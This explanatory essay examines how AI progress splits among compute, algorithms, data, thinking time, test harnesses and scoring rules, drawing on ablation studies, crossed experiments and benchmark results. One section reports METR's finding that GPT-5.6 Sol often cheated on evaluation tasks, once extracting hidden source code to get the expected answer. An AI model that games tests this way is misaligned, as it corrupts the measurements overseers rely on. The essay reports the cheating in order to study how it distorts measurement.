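If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, it would have risen roughly a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The Epoch AI post argues that algorithms alone are unlikely to explain such a gain, because the two models' designs are not that different. It suggests that much of the gain comes from better data. The rest may depend on scale, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growing compute may explain most of what earlier studies measured as algorithmic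 progress over time. If so, the residual includes a good deal of interaction between compute and methods.

### From test scores to working time

Most of these studies use test scores, but *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured how quickly people work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, such as revising a report or analysing an experiment. Merali randomly gave each person one of 13 language models or no model.

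Among people who had a model, those with a model one year newer finished in about 8 per cent less time, and those with a model trained with ten times the compute finished in 6.3 per cent less. Merali attributes 56 per cent of the yearly gain to compute and 44 per cent to algorithms, a category that again includes better data. These figures are consistent with compute growing about fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold increase is 0.7 of a tenfold one, so compute would account for 0.7 × 6.3, or about 4.4, of the 8 percentage points.

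Random assignment makes the comparison between workers fair, but it does not separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, because compute and release dates were not randomly assigned to the models. Newer models generally had both more compute and better methods. More participants would not solve this, since the split would still rest on 13 combinations of compute and date. The yearly gain itself is only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), and it is harder to estimate how much each of two correlated causes contributed than to estimate their total effect.

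The result also applies only to speed. The quality of the models' work rose with training compute when they did the tasks alone. People using the models produced better work than people without AI, but its quality did not improve from one generation of models to the next, so there was no gain across generations to divide between compute and algorithms. Merali attributes the lack of improvement to people stopping once the work is good enough.

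## Experiments that swap algorithms, data and scale

Regressions on past AI models can only use the combinations of compute and methods that developers happened to choose, but an experimenter can train models with the missing combinations. In a crossed design, the experimenter tries every combination of the factors' old and new versions, as in the imagined reruns of the London Marathon.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) used this design in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They tested SAT solvers, which are programs that check whether any choice of true and false values makes a long logical formula true. They ran three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table gives the average number solved.

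| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

Better hardware alone adds 27 solved formulas and better software alone adds 41, but together they add 138. The interaction therefore accounts for half of the rise, or 23 per cent if the rise is measured in logs. Fichte and colleagues mainly compare the totals for each change alone, 94 formulas with better software and 80 with better hardware, and conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. That comparison shows which change was worth more by itself, but it leaves out the 70 formulas that needed both.

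The interaction may be so large because programmers write solvers for the machines of their own time. One solver from 2019 solved fewer formulas than the 2016 solver on the old computer (77 against 106) but more on the new one (195 against 188). The largest modern formulas would not run on the old computer, which limited the choice of test.

### Removing one component at a time

A full crossed design quickly becomes too expensive for language models, since ten changes would require 1,024 combinations. Researchers usually settle for ablation, in which they remove one component from a finished system and measure how much performance drops. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, mostly at MIT, uses ablations to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 regression study attributed to algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues have since revised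 the paper, so older commentary quotes different figures from the current ones here.

One set of experiments started from a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent. The experiments measured how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the variants could reach. An older way of normalising the numbers that pass between layers multiplied the compute needed by 1.87. The older method of encoding word positions multiplied it by 1.44, and the older activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) by 1.17. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made less than 5 per cent difference.

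Multiplying the separate gains from these changes gives a combined gain of 3.55-fold. But when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all the changes at once, the resulting "retro" transformer needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. Multiplying separate gains also overestimated the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, predicting 21.7-fold when they measured 7.9-fold.

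They attribute this to how well the components suit one another. A Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, so swapping it in exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes. As in the earlier marathon shoe example, an ablation measures the loss from removing a component, and each loss includes the joint effect.

Adding the new components one at a time to the old transformer should then give the opposite error. Suppose, for simplicity, that there were two packages of changes. If the losses from removing each package multiply to 3.55 and the joint gain is 1.33, the gains from adding each package alone must multiply to 1.33² / 3.55, or about 0.5. Since this product is below 1, at least one package would have made the old transformer worse, and a researcher who tested it alone in 2017 would have rejected it.

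These figures may greatly overstate the interaction, because the 3.55 and the 1.33 come from different kinds of measurement. Gundlach and colleagues took the separate gains from individual training runs but the joint gain from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When the separate and joint gains are both taken from individual runs, the joint gain is 2.7-fold. The same calculation then gives 2.1 instead of 0.5 for the packages added alone, so it is possible that neither package did any harm.

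### A gain that grows with compute

The changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested at small scale added up to a gain of less than tenfold, whichever way they measured it. Published estimates for other improvements, including better data and better ways of splitting text into pieces, raise the total to about 76-fold. This is far short of 22,000-fold, so the researchers looked for improvements whose compute-equivalent gain increases with scale.

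They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to the best results at each amount of compute:

loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

C is the training compute, 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could avoid, and α determines how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. The estimates of α are 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

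The LSTM's curve is flatter, so its disadvantage grows with compute. It needs 7.9 times the modern transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives the modern transformer a gain of about 77-fold over the LSTM. The two transformers' curves have nearly the same slope, so the gain from the newer components stays roughly constant.

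The other scale-dependent change was a correction to a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, 100 times the compute meant a model about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times the data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found, with a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow about equally, or tenfold each. The mistake wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested and more as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the gain from this correction instead of measuring it, and for many models only the developer knows which rule it followed.

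Finally, they combined the gains at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total in logs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% | Experiments, extrapolated |
| Better split between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% | Calculation |
| Newer components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6-fold | 12% | Ablations and published estimates |
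| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% | |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the total on a log scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the regression estimate.

A group at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion from a literature review and some small tests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports the group's finding that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues cite the group's estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 20- to 50-fold gain at about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

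The share due to scale-dependent changes could be higher than 88 per cent. Most of the 2.6-fold gain in the third row is a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two later papers in which this gain grows with compute. The gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one paper and 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. With the 7-fold estimate, the total would be nearly 12,000-fold, and scale-dependent changes would account for about 97 per cent of it on a log scale.

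### How fragile the extrapolation is

The LSTM experiments ended below 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, so the combined estimate extends their curve more than 100,000-fold. Small errors in the slope matter a great deal over such a distance. In an earlier version of the paper, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, which means it grew with compute to the power of about 0.42. Continued to 10²³ FLOP, that becomes

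6.3 × (10⁸)^0.42 ≈ 14,000-fold

With an exponent of 0.44, the result is about 21,000-fold. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, where there are measurements, the two exponents give 26-fold and 28-fold, a difference that would be easy to miss.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this sensitivity by widening and narrowing the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25 per cent. If the curves still match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If the coefficient A stays fixed instead, the range is 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, though this test also changes the predicted losses at the sizes they trained. Scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case. An earlier version of the abstract, on the ICML conference's website, gives a total of 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure, but almost the same share for scale-dependent changes.

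Alex Fogelson, one of Gundlach's co-authors, wrote in an online discussion that a much larger or smaller total would not have affected their main results. This seems right for the claim that the transformer's gain grows with scale within the range of the experiments, but less clearly so for the 88 per cent, which depends on the slopes staying the same far outside that range. Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 regression study, points out in the Epoch AI post that the strength of scale dependence might change with scale.

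Poor tuning is another source of error, because an experimenter who tunes the old method badly will overestimate the gain from the new one. Earlier work on LSTMs recommended dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When Gundlach and colleagues left it out, the loss of a small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings might also give the LSTM a steeper scaling curve, since they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, while transformers have been studied for years. Their final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, which didn't allow an extensive search for better settings.

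The ablations also tested few innovations, and none from after 2023. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists many omitted innovations that recent Chinese models use. One is Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training), which may by itself give a twofold gain. Most such additions would increase the total gain without changing the measured difference between the LSTM and the transformer.

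### Progress relative to which baseline?

If an algorithm's gain grows with scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in their training compute, which rises every year at the historical rate. The models' compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so the measured rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

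Both numbers are correct measures of how much compute the older method would need, but in this example nobody has invented anything since the first model in the series. Byrnes makes the same point with an example in which a transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. A study that models efficiency as growing over time would record an additional tenfold gain over those seven years, or 39 per cent a year, even though the only change was a single switch from LSTMs to transformers.

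A commenter on his post doubts that the 2024 regression would make this mistake. Its data include many models from after 2018, and if later transformers did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should find no progress among them. This check requires enough models with similar compute and different dates, but compute rose over time, as the same commenter notes, which makes the estimates very noisy. The regression also assumes that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so it cannot directly represent the transformer's steeper curve.

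The choice of baseline algorithm affects the share of progress attributed to each cause, as well as the rates. For example, a retro transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP uses 1.3 million times as much compute as an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. By the published curves, an LSTM would need about 1,400 times the transformer's compute to match it. Effective compute therefore rose 1.8 billion-fold when measured in LSTM compute, and algorithms account for 34 per cent of that rise on a log scale. But a transformer could have matched the original LSTM with about a seventh of its compute. The rise is therefore 9.4 million-fold when measured in transformer compute, and algorithms account for 12 per cent of it.

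The first calculation measures the effect of switching to transformers at the later model's performance level, and the second measures it at the earlier model's. Taking logs made the order irrelevant when percentage effects were constant, but here the result still ranges from 12 to 34 per cent depending on the order, even if the curves are exactly right.

### Seven recipes and seven collections of text

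Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on text from the same collection, so their experiments cannot show what better data contributed. They say newer data sets may matter more than their estimate allows, citing an experiment published by Patel and Han in September 2026 that crossed seven versions of each factor.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published recipe for building and training a language model and one public collection of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The first collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its makers used a trained classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model.

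Patel and Han trained models with five amounts of compute between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size at each. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Loss would not have been a fair measure, since a model predicts text best when that text resembles its training data.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times the compute. If the two gains multiply, data accounts for 66 per cent of the logarithm of the combined gain. Patel and Han consider the gains mostly independent. When they trained all 49 combinations of recipe and data with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a formula that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the data explained 88 per cent of the variance in the scores.

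Changing both the recipe and the data from the 2019 to the 2025 version improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas the separate gains multiply to about 44-fold. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, data accounts for 92 per cent of the logarithm of the joint gain when it changes first and 52 per cent when it changes last.

The 88 per cent does not rule out an interaction of that size. Suppose that scores rise in proportion to the log of effective compute, that each year's recipe and data add the same amount, and that the interaction grows steadily from one corner of the grid to the other until it reduces the joint gain from 44-fold to 15-fold. The interaction would account for only 3 per cent of the variance among the 49 scores, because most of the combinations are far from the corner where both factors are newest and the additive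 formula counts part of the interaction in its average effects. A share of the variance is a poor guide to the change from start to finish, as it was in the R-squared tables for marathon shoes and entry fees.

The unit of measurement may also matter, because gains that add when measured in test scores multiply when measured in compute only if the score rises linearly with the log of compute.

Another possible reason is that gains depend on the amount of compute. With the new data, a model needs only about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the old combination at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the new recipe's gain is then measured at about a twelfth of the compute. To explain the whole discrepancy, that gain would have to fall from 3.7-fold at 10¹⁹ FLOP to about 1.25-fold at 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM changes that steeply with compute, but Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference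 in slope between older and newer transformers. Compute dependence therefore probably explains only part of the discrepancy, although a test score could behave differently from loss.

Noise could account for much of it. By the published error bars, the difference between 44 and 15 is a little over two standard errors if the three estimates are independent, but they are unlikely to be, since they share a baseline. The error bars also leave out most of the uncertainty from tuning. Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations in the grid from only one random starting point, so they cannot tell interaction from chance in the remaining 12 per cent of the variance. They used at least three starting points for the curves over different budgets.

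Some individual results are odd. The GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than the GPT-2 recipe at 10¹⁹ FLOP, although it did better at smaller budgets. The Pile dataset did much worse than the older OpenWebText, perhaps because it contains a lot of code, patents and legal opinions, which are of little use for multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Programming tests might have ranked the datasets differently.

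### Algorithms or data?

The two sets of experiments cover different periods and use different measures, which may be why they seem to support opposite sides of a dispute. Gundlach and colleagues explain most of a large gain without any improvement in data, while Patel and Han attribute about two-thirds of a smaller gain to data. Patel and Han start in 2019, after the switch to transformers. The algorithmic changes that Gundlach's team examined from that period also had small effects, except for the rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

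Loss on a fixed collection of text also reflects little of the benefit of better data. Training on textbooks and worked problems may help a model answer exam questions without helping it predict ordinary web pages. Data may therefore have contributed more than the 6.5-fold gap in Gundlach's total. Fogelson has said that he and his co-authors do not claim that data must fill the gap, or that their result explains improvements in capability more broadly. Their literature survey includes a study that found a tenfold gain for its new data set, although most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another.

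Epoch AI credits the best case for data to the researcher Millidge, who argues that developers now aim their training text at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend heavily on it, and one supplier, Surge AI, had annual revenue of more than $1 billion. Millidge compares two families of open models, Llama 2 and Qwen3, which have almost the same design but perform very differently. However, spending is weak evidence that the data improves performance, and the two families differ in the amount of compute and training as well as in data quality. Millidge also proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with fixed compute, and Patel and Han later ran a similar experiment.

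Ho favours both explanations in his post but doubts that either fully accounts for the numbers. Capabilities kept improving over the year before the post, though training compute grew little, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason. However, some studies that tried to exclude models trained on the output of larger ones still found very fast progress.

Byrnes roughly divides one fall in training cost among four causes. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software that uses the hardware more efficiently 2.5, and better data 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit that total and ran no experiment.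 Someone could check them by training nanochat's design on GPT-2's data and GPT-2's design on nanochat's data.

Without such an experiment, people can attribute the same result to algorithms or to data. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, a critic noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, used about a tenth as much compute as two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of common sense. The critic took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training collection held 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the collection used for the other models. Nobody had trained Gopher's design on that other collection, so the comparison does not show whether algorithms or data explain the difference.

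Patel and Han explain why their result may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, but a large one may learn more from a huge unfiltered collection than from repeated passes through a small, clean one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The value of better recipes, by contrast, may grow with scale. Patel and Han think much of the work on model design served to keep large training runs stable and within available memory, work that has little effect on a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP. A recipe that prevents a run 100,000 times larger from failing could be indispensable at that size yet show no gain in their grid.

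Sometimes even the list of factors is disputed. One commenter on Byrnes's post would count synthetic text as an algorithmic improvement, because a better algorithm produced it. The same commenter mentions the training of reasoning models, in which a model attempts tasks with checkable answers and learns from its successes. Neither the tasks nor the training method would produce this gain without the other. If an experiment tested all four combinations of the two factors, performance would improve only when both were present, so the entire gain would be due to interaction.

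## Elicitation and thinking time as separate causes

In the experiments on recipes and data, researchers varied how they trained a model but tested every model in the same way. Comparisons between real generations of models seldom keep the testing constant. A test score depends on the model, the harness (the software that manages the model's tools, memory and attempts during a test), how much thinking the tester allows, and the rule for marking the result. All four have changed over the same years as training compute. Testers used to show a language model a few worked examples and take its first answer, while some current tests let it work with tools for up to eight hours.

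### Pricing improvements made after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such changes in units of training compute. Davidson and colleagues collected published results on prompts, tools, fine-tuning and similar techniques, and looked for cases where a smaller model with the technique beat a larger one without it. In those cases, the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the technique's compute-equivalent gain. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. OpenAI had used about 20 times as much compute to train GPT-3, so the gain was more than 20. The tools did not significantly improve translation.

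Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. But some techniques made each answer much more expensive. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and having a second model choose among them had a gain of more than 26, but made each answer cost about 200 times as much.

Davidson and colleagues measured each gain only at the model size used in the original paper. They note that asking a model to reason step by step usually helps larger models more, and they leave open how much several techniques would achieve together, so multiplying their figures would be unreliable. The boundary between the effects of the prompt and those of the model has also moved since 2023, because developers now train models to reason step by step.

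### What the tenfold gain leaves out

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much extra training compute would raise scores as much as that training does. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to find the compute at which a GPT model would match the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They then divided that compute by the training compute of GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model from which OpenAI probably developed o1. The ratio was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for other tests and pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

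This figure counts only training compute, but reasoning models write much longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking switched off. Extended thinking multiplied that number by a further 10 to 20. A user therefore pays for roughly 20 to 60 times as much output to get the effect of ten times the training compute.

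Whether more training or longer answers cost less depends on how many answers people want. Suppose, with invented prices, that training costs $100 million and a short answer costs 1 cent. Ten times the training would cost another $900 million, and answers 30 times as long would cost another 29 cents each. Longer answers are then cheaper up to about 3 billion answers, ignoring the higher cost of running a larger model.

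Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of extended thinking. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain over its predecessor with extended thinking on and off, and found that the two contributed about equally. If a total gain of 10 is the product of two equal factors, each is about 3.2. But even with extended thinking off, the answers were longer than the predecessor's, so this method counts some of the effect of longer answers as an effect of training. Ho and Berg point out this problem but don't correct for it.

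### Longer thinking and better thinking

Toby Ord makes the correction with the same data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He plots the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several thinking budgets against the logarithm of the number of tokens and draws a straight line through them. He adds a point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes is the model that Anthropic trained to reason. The vertical gap between that point and the line is the improvement at equal length. He attributes the rest of the improvement, along the line up to the longest answers, to longer thinking.

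| Test | Improvement at equal length | Improvement from longer thinking | Share of longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a straight-line trend cannot continue indefinitely. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes levelling off as typical when thinking time increases. Ord also tries S-shaped curves on a mathematics test and still finds that longer thinking contributes more.

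The split has a deeper difficulty if training changes how well a model uses extra thinking. Let b₀ and b₁ be the points that the older model and the reasoning model gain per unit of log length, and let n₀ and n₁ be the lengths of the short and long answers. Then

gain from longer thinking = b₁ × log (n₁ / n₀) = b₀ × log (n₁ / n₀) + (b₁ − b₀) × log (n₁ / n₀)

The older model could have achieved the gain in the first term on the right without reasoning training. The second term is the interaction, and Ord's method attributes all of it to thinking, which changes last.

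His chart shows the older model as a single point, so nobody can read b₀ from it. On MATH level 5, the reasoning model gained 28 points from answers up to 30 times as long, or about 19 points for every tenfold increase. The table shows how the share attributed to longer thinking depends on what the older model would have gained from the same increase.

| Older model's gain from 30 times the tokens | Share of thinking if it changes first | Share if it changes last (Ord) | Shapley share |
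|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 82% | 41% |
| 14 points | 41% | 82% | 62% |
| 28 points | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In every row, Ord's 82 per cent is the correct figure for the loss if the reasoning model had to answer as briefly as the old one. He also writes that the training teaches the model to make productive use of longer reasoning, which suggests that b₀ is smaller than b₁ and that the last row attributes too much to thinking. The first row probably attributes too little to it, because Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows that models without reasoning training, such as Llama and Gemma, also gain from more computation per problem. However, those gains may come from many separate attempts, which help only if someone can recognise the correct one.

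An experimenter could settle the matter for one pair of models by giving the older model the same token budget as the newer one and the best available way of using it. Ord's comparison also depends on his guess about the base model. If Anthropic improved anything besides reasoning between the two releases, the improvement at equal length includes the effect of those changes, and the table overstates the effect of reasoning training.

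Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to treating all extra computation as longer thinking. Larger tasks also take more computation, just as a person writes more during a week-long project than during a ten-minute task. The article measures computing cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same work, and counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from raising that fraction. In another article, Redwood Research estimates that running leading models costs roughly 3 per cent of the human cost on tasks they can complete half the time, and that this fraction has not risen. The objection matters for tests in which better models move on to longer tasks, but it does not affect the split for Claude, because both models answered the same questions.

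An improvement that came from long thinking one year may come from better training data the next. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that much of the progress on benchmarks required more expensive models, yet the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that smaller models can be trained to imitate the written-out reasoning of leading ones.

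### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, scored by comparing a player's number of moves with a human baseline. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects. It scored 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

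| Thinking level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The crossed design shows how the harness and the thinking level interact. Compared with no thinking in the Standard harness, maximum thinking alone adds 27.5 points and switching the harness alone adds 61.5. Together they add 63.4, so the interaction is −25.6 points. Thinking accounts for 43 per cent of the combined rise if it changes first and 3 per cent if it changes last.

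Part of the reason is that a score of 96.7 per cent leaves little room for improvement. In log-odds, which stretch the scale near 100 per cent, the interaction shrinks to −5 per cent of the rise. But it is −29 per cent when the comparison starts from low thinking instead of none, because the model did worse with low thinking than with none in the Standard harness. Unless that odd result was due to chance, the choice of scale does not fully explain the interaction.

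OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers a mechanism. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning made much of that repeated thinking unnecessary. The labels also don't measure the budget, since the run labelled "none" cost the most in both harnesses. The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every level.

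News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the new model accounts for 54.9 of the 92.1 points between the two scores, or 60 per cent. Comparing the models on the better harness instead requires Sol's score with that harness. On a different, public set of games, OpenAI raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent with settings similar to the better harness's. If Sol's 7.8 per cent rose in the same proportion, to about 22 per cent, the new model would account for 84 per cent of the difference.

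### One set of runs under three scoring rules

The marking rule can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. But the model often cheated. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

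If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then have no data. If cheating counts as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, about 24 times the lowest estimate. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement.

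For a model that never cheats, all three rules give the same result. The rule's effect therefore depends on the model, and the choice of rule affects the trend as well as single scores. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness, so a lenient rule would add more to Sol's horizon than to its predecessors' and make progress look faster. The amount of cheating may also depend on the wording of the instructions, which is part of the harness.

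### Are harness gains equal across models?

If a better harness helped every model equally, an analyst could subtract its effect from the trend. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 63 on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
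|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra solves 7 more tasks in the PI harness than in OpenHands, while Claude Opus 5 solves 17 fewer, which reverses their order. Kimi K3 solves the same number in both. Replacing Kimi in OpenHands with GPT in PI would raise the total from 7 tasks to 38. The change of harness would account for none of the 31 extra tasks if it came before the change of model, and for 7 of them if it came after.

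Average differences between models account for 88 per cent of the variance among the 20 results, average differences between harnesses for 2 per cent, and the interaction between the two, which here includes chance, for 10 per cent. On TUA-Bench, a test of general computer work where the models' scores are closer together, the shares are 33, 30 and 37 per cent. Lewontin's warning about variance also applies, because the shares depend on which models the researchers included.

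Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so some of the interaction is noise. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this kind of noise by running seven models in three harnesses and repeating some runs unchanged. On 45 difficult coding tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of the tasks, and so did changing the harness. Averaged over the models, no harness was reliably better than another. If repeats on Terminal-Bench 4 also changed 13 per cent of outcomes, noise would produce about a fifth of the interaction there. On the more pessimistic assumption that every task has the same chance of success for a given model and harness, noise would produce about half.

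Some differences are too large or too consistent to be noise. Liu and Han found that the OpenCode harness trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model on 445 tasks, but led one of those harnesses by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the difficult tasks. Other comparisons of models across harnesses partly support this finding. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8's score varies by 22.5 points across four harnesses, while GLM-5.1's varies by less than 1. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), which tests compliance with banking rules, finds only suggestive evidence of an interaction (p = 0.07).

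The transcripts Li and colleagues read explain why the same harness can help one model and hurt another. PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can use up the time left in the test. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its commands in PI. Kimi K3 more often needed the harness to catch its mistakes. OpenHands stopped 48 of Kimi's runs because the model kept repeating an edit command with a required part missing. Kimi avoided this error in openJiuwen, which provided separate tools for writing and editing.

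Whether better models need harnesses less depends on the task. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared a simple harness and an elaborate one with ten models. When the task was repairing reported software bugs, the elaborate harness helped weaker models most. On larger, more open-ended tasks, only sufficiently capable models could reliably use it. The interaction between model capability and harness is therefore negative for bug repair and positive for the larger tasks, so an analyst cannot apply a single harness correction to the whole history of AI progress.

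Training and harness also interact. Li and colleagues cite the Polar project, in which reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) improved one model by 0.6 points in its developer's harness and by 22.6 points in another. A trend measured in one harness could therefore show almost no effect from training that made a large difference in another.

### Did reasoning models make progress faster?

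Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of progress for the combined effect of these changes. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early data and compares their predictions with later results, mainly from the following six months. Progress accelerated on three measures: Epoch AI's general index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

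The acceleration is better established than its cause. For each measure, several smoothly accelerating curves that ignore the type of model predict nearly as well as fits that account for it. Most recent leading models are also reasoning models, so a trend line for reasoning models mostly describes recent models. Non-reasoning models are still being released, but they are a poor control group if developers have put their best methods and most of their effort into reasoning models.

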